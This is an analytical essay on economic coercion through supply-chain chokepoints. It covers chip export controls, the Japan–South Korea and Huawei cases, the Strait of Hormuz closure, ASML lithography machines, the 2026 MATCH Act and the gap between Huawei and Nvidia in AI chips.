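A state can also let its own institutions decay. Farrell (2025), in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, argues that the Trump administration is doing this, quoting the Foreign Affairs article's charge that it is "gutting institutional capacity to analyze information and coordinate policy". The November 2026 rule shows that the United States can still issue orders with worldwide reach, so it has not lost the privilege, but some signs suggest it uses the privilege less well. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts that BIS announced new direct product rules for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule, however, remained unresolved for 18 months after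 the government stopped enforcing it, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied. BIS also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which could mean that the government was coordinating well or that BIS, its specialist agency, had lost influence.

Weak institutions probably hinder coercion more than they hinder denial. Denying a rival AI chips mainly requires a government to keep refusing licences, but coercion also requires it to state its demands clearly, recognise when the rival has complied, and then restore access as promised.

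## What happened when states tried to coerce with and without a hub?

Both of Farrell and Newman's case studies involved networks with hubs, so they can't show what happens when a state tries to coerce others without one. The chip industry allows a closer comparison. Japan and the United States each tried to use the industry against a foreign target in 2019 and 2020, with very different results. Beaumier and Cartwright divide the industry into four networks and use them to explain the difference.

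### Four networks in one industry

Beaumier and Cartwright used 2019 customs data for materials, production equipment and assembled chips. They added up each country's exports to indicate how much others rely on it, and its imports to indicate how much it relies on others.

Customs officers do not record chip designs in the same way, so the researchers mapped the design network by counting patent citations (references in a patent to earlier inventions) from 1956 to 2019. They included only inventions whose owners had applied for patents in Europe, the United States and Japan, because owners are unlikely to pay for three applications for an invention of little value. This filter also reduces the effect of Chinese subsidies that had encouraged firms to file too many patents.

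| Network | Data | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Patent citations, 1956–2019 | United States far ahead, Japan a distant second |
| Materials | Trade in silicon and hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | China, the largest exporter of both |
| Production equipment | Trade in chipmaking equipment, 2019 | Japan, the United States and the Netherlands |
| Assembled chips | Trade in finished chips, 2019 | Taiwan and South Korea as exporters, China as importer |

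Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that no state is central in more than one of these networks. Even a country that leads one of them may be easy to avoid. China produces 64 per cent of the world's silicon, but most of what it exports is too impure for chips. South Korea and Germany specialise in purifying silicon and supply 69 per cent of China's imports of the pure material. Many other countries could mine silicon if China stopped selling it.

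The conclusion is slightly too simple, because the United States leads in design and is also one of the three largest exporters of equipment. Whether it is central in one network or two depends on how we define "central". Patent citations are also an indirect measure of power. They show whose ideas other inventors built on, but the count begins in 1956, and many of the patents in it expired long ago and can be used without permission. The market for design software is better evidence, because American companies hold more than 95 per cent of it and a supplier can refuse to renew a licence.

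### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered several Japanese companies to pay compensation for forcing Koreans to work for them during the Second World War. Japan's government objected that a 1965 treaty had settled the matter. On 1 July 2019 it announced that Japanese firms would need a separate licence for every sale to South Korea of three chemicals: fluorinated polyimide (a plastic), photoresist, and hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers. A licence could take up to 90 days. Japan's official reason was that South Korea had been careless with goods that have military uses, but many observers saw the measure as retaliation for the court rulings.

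Japan appeared to be in a strong position. According to reports at the time, it made as much as 70 per cent of the hydrogen fluoride used for chips and 90 per cent of the other two chemicals. *Disrupting Supply Chains* describes all three as critical for making chips and OLED screens, and Samsung, SK Hynix and LG had built complex supply chains that relied on them.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated the effect by comparing these sales with Japan's exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of similar products to South Korea. In the third quarter of 2019, exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea were 96.8 per cent lower than expected from this comparison, and the effect lasted into 2021. Exports of the other two chemicals did not clearly fall. Among photoresists, the new rule covered only those used in EUV lithography,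 which made up less than 1 per cent of their customs category by quantity. In December 2019 Japan also began to allow three-year licences for some photoresist sales.

Japan had been buying raw hydrogen fluoride from China, purifying it and selling it on, so its advantage lay in purification. To replace the Japanese supply, South Korea drew on its reserves, bought more from China, Taiwan and the United States, and expanded its own purification plants with help from Japanese firms. Its total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed relative to those of other products.

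South Korea turned to Belgium for photoresist, and the value of those imports rose to more than ten times the expected level in the same quarter. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Korean firms had begun buying the expensive EUV kind. According to press reports cited by Makioka and Zhang, Samsung's new supplier was a joint venture between the Belgian research centre IMEC and JSR, a Japanese company.

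Samsung got round the Japanese government while still depending partly on a Japanese firm. Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that Japanese companies were central to the supply of these chemicals, but Japan itself was less so. If Japan had had something like the American foreign direct product rule, it might have been able to restrict sales from the Belgian plant too. Japan's limited legal reach may therefore have contributed to the attempt's failure, along with South Korea's access to other suppliers.

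The licences caused some disruption. In the third quarter of 2019, South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany briefly fell by more than 97 per cent relative to the comparison. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers may have postponed buying machines because they were unsure they could get the chemicals to run them. By 2021, however, South Korea's chip exports were only 1.2 per cent below their 2018 peak.

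Total exports are a crude measure of the damage. Demand for memory chips fell in the second half of 2019, which would have hurt South Korea anyway, and the pandemic soon followed. Japan required licences rather than banning sales, so we cannot tell how well South Korea would have coped with a full embargo. Japan also made no open demand, so it is hard to say exactly what the coercion was meant to achieve.

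### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. The US government hoped to stop Huawei from buying American-made chips and to deprive its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, of the software and equipment needed to produce its own chips.

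This largely failed, because Huawei could still get chips from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. One of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufactured almost all of HiSilicon's designs. American chip companies that used foreign foundries could also keep supplying Huawei, while those with factories in the United States could not. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that the controls risked leaving American manufacturers worse off.

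In August 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology or software. The foundries had to choose between Huawei's business and their access to American software, intellectual property and machines, and they gave up Huawei. Huawei's chairman later said the measure was costing the company as much as $30 billion a year. The company, which had been second only to Samsung in smartphone sales, dropped out of the top five.

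The United States had too small a share of the trade in assembled chips to cut Huawei off alone, so it used its hold over one network to control the leading producers in another. Beaumier and Cartwright call this cross-network weaponisation.

The method has three requirements. First, the producers in the second network must depend on the state's hub in the first. Second, the target must have no good alternative to those producers. If any foundry had been able to make equally advanced chips without American technology, Huawei could have moved its orders there. Third, the state needs a law that connects the two networks, so that it can punish a foreign firm for its sales to others. In the ring of six firms, a government had to close two to divide the others. The American rule had a similar effect on Taiwan and South Korea without requiring direct American control of either country's foundries.

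Beaumier and Cartwright attribute the success to American dominance in design. That seems only partly right, because the foundries also stood to lose American machines, which belong to the equipment network. The case does not show that design software and patents alone could have achieved the same result.

Comparing Huawei's position before and after August 2020 is more informative than comparing it with South Korea's, because the target, the industry and the state applying the pressure all stayed the same. The $30 billion estimate is Huawei's own, and the company's decline may have had other causes. The pandemic disrupted the smartphone market, and the United States had been pressing its allies since 2018 to limit Huawei's role in their 5G networks. But neither explains why the foundries stopped making Huawei's chips when the rule changed.

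The comparison is less useful as a test of structural asymmetry, because foundries relied on American technology in both 2019 and 2020, while the law changed in between. It is therefore strong evidence that a state needs legal reach, but only indirect evidence that it needs a hub. The evidence for a hub is that the new law would have had little effect if the foundries could easily have replaced their American tools.

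The United States coerced TSMC and the other foundries, which changed their behaviour to avoid a penalty, but it only denied Huawei access to advanced chips. Drezner describes a similar pattern in finance, where the first Trump administration's sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not led to concessions but its threats against third parties had worked on European allies. He concludes that control of a network makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee that the target will give in.

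### Oil and the Strait of Hormuz

Farrell and Newman gave oil as an example of a market that would be hard to weaponise, which they thought had "no single point of control". Yet in 2026 Iran used the oil trade to put severe pressure on much richer countries. Emily Meierding's analysis, as Beaumier and Cartwright summarise it, helps explain how both can be true. It divides the oil and gas business into three networks: sales, transport by sea or pipeline, and finance, which includes payment and insurance.

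Sales come closest to an evenly connected network. A seller that loses one customer can usually find another, perhaps at a lower price. *Inducing New Bilateral Oil Interdependencies* finds that sanctions on Russia before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine pushed it to look for new customers while China was looking for new supplies, and the two became highly interdependent. When western governments tried to buy less Russian oil after the invasion, Russia again found other markets.

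The United States and its allies then turned to the other two networks. They planned to limit access to shipping and insurance for Russian oil so that buyers elsewhere would have to respect a price cap, which was another attempt at cross-network weaponisation. Meierding adds that the American navy gives the United States some power over transport, though less than it has through finance.

The Strait of Hormuz, part of the transport network, is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea and is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point. According to *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026), 20 to 21 million barrels of oil a day passed through it in 2023, about a fifth of what the world consumed. About a fifth of the trade in liquefied natural gas also went that way, mostly from Qatar.

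Iran closed the strait in the first days of the American and Israeli war against it, which began in February 2026. Fishman explains that analysts had thought this unlikely because they expected Iran to need large numbers of sea mines, which would also have blocked its own oil exports. Iran instead attacked a few ships with fairly cheap drones and missiles. Shipping companies decided the route was too dangerous for oil from other Gulf states, while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing.

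The closure came close to passing the first three of our tests. Wood points out that Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea and the United Arab Emirates has one to the port of Fujairah, outside the strait, so Fishman's claim that there are no alternative routes is too strong. But these pipelines can carry only part of the oil, and nobody can build another quickly. The losses were also unequal, at least at first, because Iran could keep exporting while its neighbours could not.

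Having many oil suppliers protected consumers less against the closure than it would have against a single seller's refusal to supply them. If one exporter refuses to supply Japan, Japan can buy from another and the exporter can sell its oil elsewhere. But when ships cannot collect a large part of the world's oil, there is less for everyone, and buyers have to compete for the rest. Even countries that bought nothing from the Gulf faced higher prices. The closure was therefore a powerful weapon, but Iran could not confine the price rise to its enemies, even though it could choose which ships to threaten.

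In Fishman's account, soaring energy prices forced the United States to change its war aims. If so, a state successfully coerced an opponent with far more economic and military power. But governments at war change their aims for many reasons, including military setbacks and opposition at home, so the effect of oil prices is difficult to isolate.

The case supports the claim that a hub gives leverage, but fits the rest of Farrell and Newman's theory less well. Iran used force to change what foreign shipping companies thought was safe, much as the United States uses sanctions law to change what banks think is safe, but it needed no licensing agency or legal authority over those companies. If weaponised interdependence is defined as the use of authority over a hub, the closure is probably closer to a blockade.

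In a footnote to their remark about oil, Farrell and Newman acknowledged that there might be more complex strategic questions, and cited a study of Iran's threat to the Strait of Hormuz. Their example is still misleading if "the oil market" means the whole business of getting oil from a well to a customer, because an industry with thousands of buyers and sellers can still depend on a single passage.

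### Tariffs and masks

The American tariffs of 2025 relied on market size. President Trump argued that other countries would have to give way because the United States had "the biggest market in the world", but, as Fishman points out, exporters could still sell elsewhere. Brazil's and China's record exports show that a targeted country could limit the damage, though not that every government resisted. A small country that sells most of its exports to the United States might well make concessions, as a theory based on bilateral dependence would predict.

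China's position in medical masks in early 2020 was much closer to a monopoly, since about three-quarters of American masks came from there. When China kept more masks for its own population, American officials discouraged the public from wearing them so that doctors and nurses would have enough. By that summer there were enough for state and local governments to make masks compulsory. The episode shows how briefly a dominant supplier could have used its position, though China was dealing with an emergency and does not seem to have been trying to coerce the United States. Drezner says that fears of China exploiting its place in medical supply chains proved exaggerated.

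### How much can so few cases show?

At least four attempts at coercion relied on something other than a hub, or on a position that turned out to be avoidable, and achieved less than the governments behind them wanted. These were Japan's licences, the first Huawei listing, the reduction in purchases of Russian oil and the American tariffs. The 2020 Huawei rule and the closure of Hormuz relied on a hub and did much more damage.

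The theory predicts this pattern, but four disappointments are a small sample. If coercion without a hub succeeded half the time, four independent attempts would all fail by chance about once in 16 times. If it succeeded 30% of the time, all four would fail about once in four times. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that coercion without a hub usually works, but it cannot rule out a moderate success rate. These cases are also well known because something interesting happened in them, so they are not a random sample.

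The theory also becomes circular if we call something a hub only when coercion works, because then no case could contradict it. In the summer of 2019, Japan's market shares made the three chemicals look like a perfect chokepoint, but South Korea then found other suppliers, which showed that Japan's position was weaker. To avoid circularity, researchers have to judge the alternatives beforehand. They could have done so fairly well for hydrogen fluoride, since Taiwan could already purify it and most of the raw material came from China. Photoresist would have been harder to judge, because Japan supplied 88 per cent of South Korea's imports in 2018 and the Belgian source of the advanced kind was barely visible in the trade figures.

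Targets' precautions also affect which cases we see. Drezner notes that many attempts at weaponised interdependence have failed because the targets saw the threat coming and prepared for it. Coercion has succeeded relatively rarely in energy and transport, which Drezner attributes partly to governments' visible role in those networks. A country may hesitate to rely on a foreign state's pipeline but readily join a messaging system run by private banks.

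Russian gas illustrates this problem and also shows that having a hub does not guarantee results. Since the 1990s Russia has used its control of pipelines to press its neighbours for concessions, with uneven results, according to Drezner. At the peak, it also supplied about 40 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. Wood describes how Europe had to find replacements quickly and at great cost when Russia sharply reduced those supplies after invading Ukraine. These losses show that damage alone is a poor measure of successful coercion, but they do not contradict the claim that a state needs a hub.

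Farrell and Newman described their two case studies as a "plausibility probe", a first check on whether a theory deserves further testing. The later cases test the theory a little harder because they include failures. But in the two best-documented cases, Japan's and Huawei's, legal reach also varied, either along with the network or while the network stayed the same. A better test of structural asymmetry would compare the results when one government uses the same legal powers over several products, some with a single source and others with many.

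## Does chipmaking equipment meet the condition?

Chipmaking equipment allows something close to that test. The United States and its allies use similar export laws to keep several kinds of machine from China, and the kinds differ in how many companies can supply them. Only ASML sells EUV lithography machines. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the established sellers of immersion DUV machines, the most capable type that doesn't use EUV light. American, Japanese, Dutch and Chinese firms all make tools for deposition, etching and inspection. The table shows whether each kind meets the condition, with China as the target.

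| Equipment | No route around it | Slow replacement | Unequal loss | Legal reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Yes, for the most advanced chips | Yes, probably into the 2030s | Yes | Yes, while the Dutch and American governments agree | Meets the condition |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Partly, as China already owns hundreds of machines | Yes, for now | Weaker, as ASML still sells a lot to China | Yes, but the allies disagree about using it | Partly meets it |
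| Deposition, etching and inspection | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Weaker, as American firms sell a lot to China | Yes, over American tools | Only some tools meet it |

Controls have worked best on EUV machines, which have only one supplier, as the theory predicts. But governments also restricted these machines earlier and more strictly than other chipmaking equipment, so the effect of the network's structure is again hard to separate from the effect of the law.

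### How an EUV machine works

DUV machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long, so it can print much finer patterns. But almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

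The machine produces the light by firing droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where a laser vaporises 50,000 of them every second, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Each droplet becomes a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a New Yorker article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus that puts the plasma at fifty times the temperature of the sun's surface. Even a nanometre of tin debris would spoil the mirrors that collect the light, so the machine constantly pumps hydrogen through the chamber to keep them clean.

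More mirrors carry the light to the mask, which holds the chip's pattern, and then to the wafer. Each mirror reflects roughly 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The light source must therefore be very powerful and the mirrors almost perfect. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

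The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML has no other source for them. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, makes light sources, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers that hit the tin. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A rival would have to match these suppliers or persuade them to supply it, then get all the parts to work together around the clock. The research was also so expensive that in 2012 three of ASML's main customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and helped pay for the work.

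ASML depends on Zeiss for mirrors much as chipmakers depend on ASML for EUV machines, so in principle the German government could stop EUV production by withholding the mirrors. But ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so Zeiss would lose its market for these mirrors, and German industry would share in the resulting shortage of advanced chips. Zeiss passes the test of having no substitute, but the losses from a cutoff would be much closer to equal.

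### Few customers, many dependants

An EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, and nearly all its EUV customers are large chipmakers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. Most of the companies that depend on ASML never deal with it. Nvidia designs processors that TSMC prints on ASML's machines, and cloud companies rent those processors to AI developers, who may not know which machines printed them.

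*Artificial Intelligence* gives leading-edge lithography the maximum concentration score of 10,000, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing and about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models. It also argues that a higher price for an input so far up the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, so the greater danger is losing the input.

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so Chinese chipmakers have turned to multi-patterning, in which a factory prints one fine pattern in two, three or four partial DUV exposures. SMIC, China's leading foundry, sold 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022 and is developing a 5-nanometre process. (These names refer to generations of technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 per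 cent of the chips work. If the cost figure is per wafer and 80 per cent of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip could cost nearly six times as much as one from TSMC.

China can make chips a few years behind the best without EUV, though at high cost. Nobody has shown a way to make the newest chips with DUV at a bearable cost, so under the detour rule ASML is very close to being a critical node. The losses from the EUV ban are also unequal. ASML loses only potential sales, because it has no existing EUV sales in China. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China produces 1 to 2 per cent as much as the American-led chip industry, though this figure presumably counts only advanced chips. The ban is probably one of the largest causes of that gap.

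The ban succeeds in denying China EUV machines. But the allies are not offering to lift it in exchange for a change in Chinese policy, so its success is little evidence as to whether control of the machines could change the Chinese government's behaviour.

### A Dutch machine under American pressure

The Netherlands has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. The American Enterprise Institute attributes the ban to the Dutch government, while The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, reports that the United States barred China from buying the machines. Both are right in a way, because the Dutch government decides on the licences and the American government pressed it to refuse them.

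Some of that pressure comes from ASML's reliance on parts from Cymer, which is in California. The United States could use its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over Dutch machines that rely on Cymer's technology, even though ASML owns Cymer. But it could hardly carry out its most extreme threat, to stop Cymer from supplying ASML, because Intel and TSMC would soon be unable to get new machines and American chip designers would suffer as well.

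That gives the United States a good reason to rely on diplomacy and narrower threats. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reportedly agreed informally in Washington to restrict sales of certain lithography machines to China. They never published the details, but all three governments have since announced their own controls.

Europe could use the same dependence itself. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML's machines give Europe "great leverage" in the chip supply chain. Farrell thinks the European Union has trouble building this kind of power because authority is split between the union and its member states. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence without waiting for the rest of the union, but may then face American or Chinese pressure largely alone.

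ASML has little say in this. When Lewis-Kraus asked Benschop, an ASML vice-president, about the company's status as a choke point, he replied, "When I learned that word, I thought, I don't want to be choked."

### Why DUV is a weaker point of control

The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of the market for immersion DUV machines at 90 per cent, while ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) puts it at 98.7 per cent. ASML sold 129 of these machines in 2024, so its rivals would have sold about 14 at the lower share and about two at the higher. Either share gives a concentration score above 8,000, which makes DUV look almost as good a chokepoint as EUV. China has bought mainly from ASML and partly from Nikon, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. The Dutch and Japanese governments could block sales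 from both companies if they acted together.

The larger difficulty is the number of machines China already owns. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, or about 90 machines worth $5 billion to $7 billion. They had time to stockpile because the Netherlands did not extend its controls to a wider range of immersion machines until September 2024. China now relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026).

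A rough calculation suggests how much that stock could produce. One of ASML's immersion machines can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it runs continuously. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and multi-patterning repeats about a dozen of them, so this estimate assumes 110 exposures per wafer. It also assumes that each wafer holds 80 large processor dies and that one in five works. Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would then take 100,000 wafers and 11 million exposures. Five machines running continuously could do that, as could 14 working at a third of the speed.

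China's machines also have to print phone processors, memory and much else, and the yield could be lower than one in five. Still, the number of lithography machines is probably not Huawei's main constraint. Stopping new sales would make it harder for China to expand production, but would not prevent it from producing at roughly its present scale.

A ban on DUV sales would also cost ASML much more than the EUV ban does. Its sales to China reached nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. China's share was about 30 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, and roughly 16 per cent in the first half of 2026. The decline makes a ban less damaging to ASML, but according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a proposed American law restricting its sales still puts as much as $9 billion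 of them at risk.

Most of that loss would fall on the Netherlands, while the United States would choose the policy. The test of unequal loss therefore gives different answers for the two governments, which helps explain why they disagree. American buyers would also be hurt, though less. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML. Cutting them off would raise memory prices during a shortage that many expect to last well into the 2030s.

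### Why servicing may matter more than sales

Immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it in China. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing affects machines that China already has but cannot maintain by itself.

Suppose China has 343 machines and would buy 40 more next year. A sales ban would leave it with 343 instead of 383. If a servicing ban put a quarter of the existing machines out of action within a year, China would have 257 left, plus any new ones it bought. The damage from a servicing ban depends on how quickly machines fail without ASML's help, and there is little public evidence on that. It might build up slowly, because Chinese factories could strip some machines to repair others, and local engineers can probably do some of the servicing already.

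Servicing also seems better suited to coercion. A government cannot take back a machine once the buyer has it, but the buyer keeps needing maintenance. The government can block that maintenance, state its demand and allow servicing again if the target complies. Regular visits may also give ASML's engineers some idea of what a factory is doing with its machines, a small panopticon effect that a complete ban would end.

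Chiu argues that servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up China's work on its own lithography machines. One likely reason is that a new machine has to be proven on a working production line, where foreign tools still do much of the other work. Chiu also thinks the United States could respond under existing export rules.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The US House of Representatives' version, *MATCH Act* (2026), would require the US government to ask allies for countrywide controls on the equipment that China finds hardest to replace. The government would also ask them to refuse licences for exports to certain Chinese factories and for servicing there. If the allies did not act in time, the United States would impose stricter controls alone.

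The MATCH Act's sponsors complained that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named firms (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). They also said that American controls are stricter than those of close allies, which puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, gave a strategic reason for restricting equipment: China could make up for weaker AI chips by producing more of them.

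ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law. Until now the executive branch has been able to tighten or relax them. Fixing them in law might make a policy of denial more convincing, but it would also make it harder for a president to trade access for a concession.

Negotiators later softened the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban, and that allies would have 150 days to bring their rules into line. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the softened act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*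 that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy.

The Dutch government formally rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament also supported ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then arranged talks in Washington for the week of the bill's release. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on such restrictions through consultation (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML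 may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The act could also affect the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

The dispute is mainly about who decides on export controls. The Netherlands already bars EUV exports to China and restricts some DUV machines, and Japan has its own controls. But the Dutch cabinet insists on making these decisions itself. It also has to consider that China might retaliate against Europe by withholding rare earths.

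### How close is China to replacing ASML?

According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, China's government aimed in its *Made in China 2025* plans to have domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. It missed the first date, but not by much if the start of production counts. In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun to produce immersion machines. The company had absorbed teams from two other lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). A day earlier, The Information had reported that an unnamed Shanghai company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT.

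ASML's shares fell sharply on the news, but the same person told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said a chipmaker has to know how many good chips a machine yields, how accurately it lines up one layer with the next, how fast it works and whether it stays reliable over thousands of wafers. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial use. At the end of October, Chiu still thought the machines were not ready for production.

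According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), SMEE says it buys more than 90 per cent of the key components for its lithography machines in China, and it is moving into volume production. That would leave foreign governments with fewer parts to withhold, although a single missing part can still stop a machine. The figure also does not measure how well the machines perform.

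The planned output is also small. By the end of 2027 China would have 25 Aishengna machines, about 7 per cent of the 343 it now relies on for advanced chips. At 20 a year, it would need about 17 years to build that many. If output doubled every year after 2027, China would have more than 343 in 2031, assuming each machine did as much work as one of ASML's.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The five machines in the July reports still need testing and are not commercial-scale production, although ChinaTechNews.com presented the reports as an embarrassment for that forecast. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. That seems late if the first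 deliveries go well. A few working machines within a year or two and a full replacement in the early or mid-2030s would fit the evidence better, but the uncertainty is large.

EUV will take China longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype but was years from production. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put the Chinese work about where ASML's was that year. Chipmakers began mass production with EUV machines around 2019, so repeating ASML's progress at the same speed would take about 15 years. China could be faster because it knows that the method works and its government is willing to pay for it. But it still has to produce its own equivalents of Zeiss's mirrors and Cymer's light sources, so the official target of 2030 looks unlikely.

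### Deposition, etching and inspection

This equipment includes the machines that deposit and etch each layer and the tools that inspect chips for defects. The main American makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron is an important Japanese rival. China has more of its own suppliers of this equipment than of lithography machines. An older article in War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese company Advanced Micro-fabrication Equipment could make some etching tools for 5-nanometre chips and had sent tools to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. Those chipmakers could buy American tools freely, so at least some Chinese tools must have been good enough to compete.

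The most advanced tools are harder to replace, but a company's nationality does not automatically put all its products under its government's control. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole* gives the example of a Lam etching chamber that chipmakers need for the newest kind of transistor. Lam could not send it to China from its American factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese factory from Malaysia, provided that no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The foreign direct product rule can close gaps like this for the tools it covers.

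The United States would also bear more of the cost of a cut-off here. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about twice what IO+ estimated ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. Direct shipments from the United States to China had fallen by 34 per cent, so factories in other countries may have supplied part of the difference.

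A chip factory needs deposition, etching and inspection tools, so losing access to one type with no substitute could be enough to stop it. Inspection is probably the best candidate, because KLA leads much of that market. Multi-patterning, which China uses in place of EUV, adds deposition and etching steps between exposures, so it also makes China more dependent on good tools for those steps. A government looking for leverage would have to compare the best Chinese version of each tool with the foreign one, because tools in this category range from easy to very hard to replace.

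## Do AI chip design, fabrication, memory and packaging meet the condition?

Unlike EUV lithography, most other stages of making an AI chip have more than one capable supplier. This doesn't help China if the alternative suppliers also have to obey the US government, so we need to count governments as well as firms. The American hold over AI processors and advanced foundries is therefore stronger than you would expect from market shares. Advanced packaging looks like a near-monopoly but gives much less leverage over China.

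### Nvidia and its rivals

Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips above 85 per cent. That figure probably understates Google's role, because Google has mostly kept the AI chips it designs, called TPUs, for its own data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google had more computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs. According to Epoch AI (2026), the chip company Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon also designs AI chips, and AMD competes with Nvidia.

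These alternatives matter to an American cloud company negotiating a price with Nvidia. They do little for China, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom are all American and the export rules cover any chip above a certain performance level, whoever designed it. Huawei is the largest supplier outside American control. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant sales of its Ascend chips outside China, so Huawei is mainly an alternative to Nvidia for Chinese buyers.

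Huawei is a limited alternative to Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these figures give Huawei about 1/28 of Nvidia's total computing performance, which Somala and Bye round to a 25-fold gap. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

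The main reason is that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei is trying to compensate by putting more silicon in each chip and linking up to 8,192 chips in one system, whereas Nvidia tightly links 72. But in a system that large, distant chips have slower connections than neighbouring ones. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other from 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028, with better dies.

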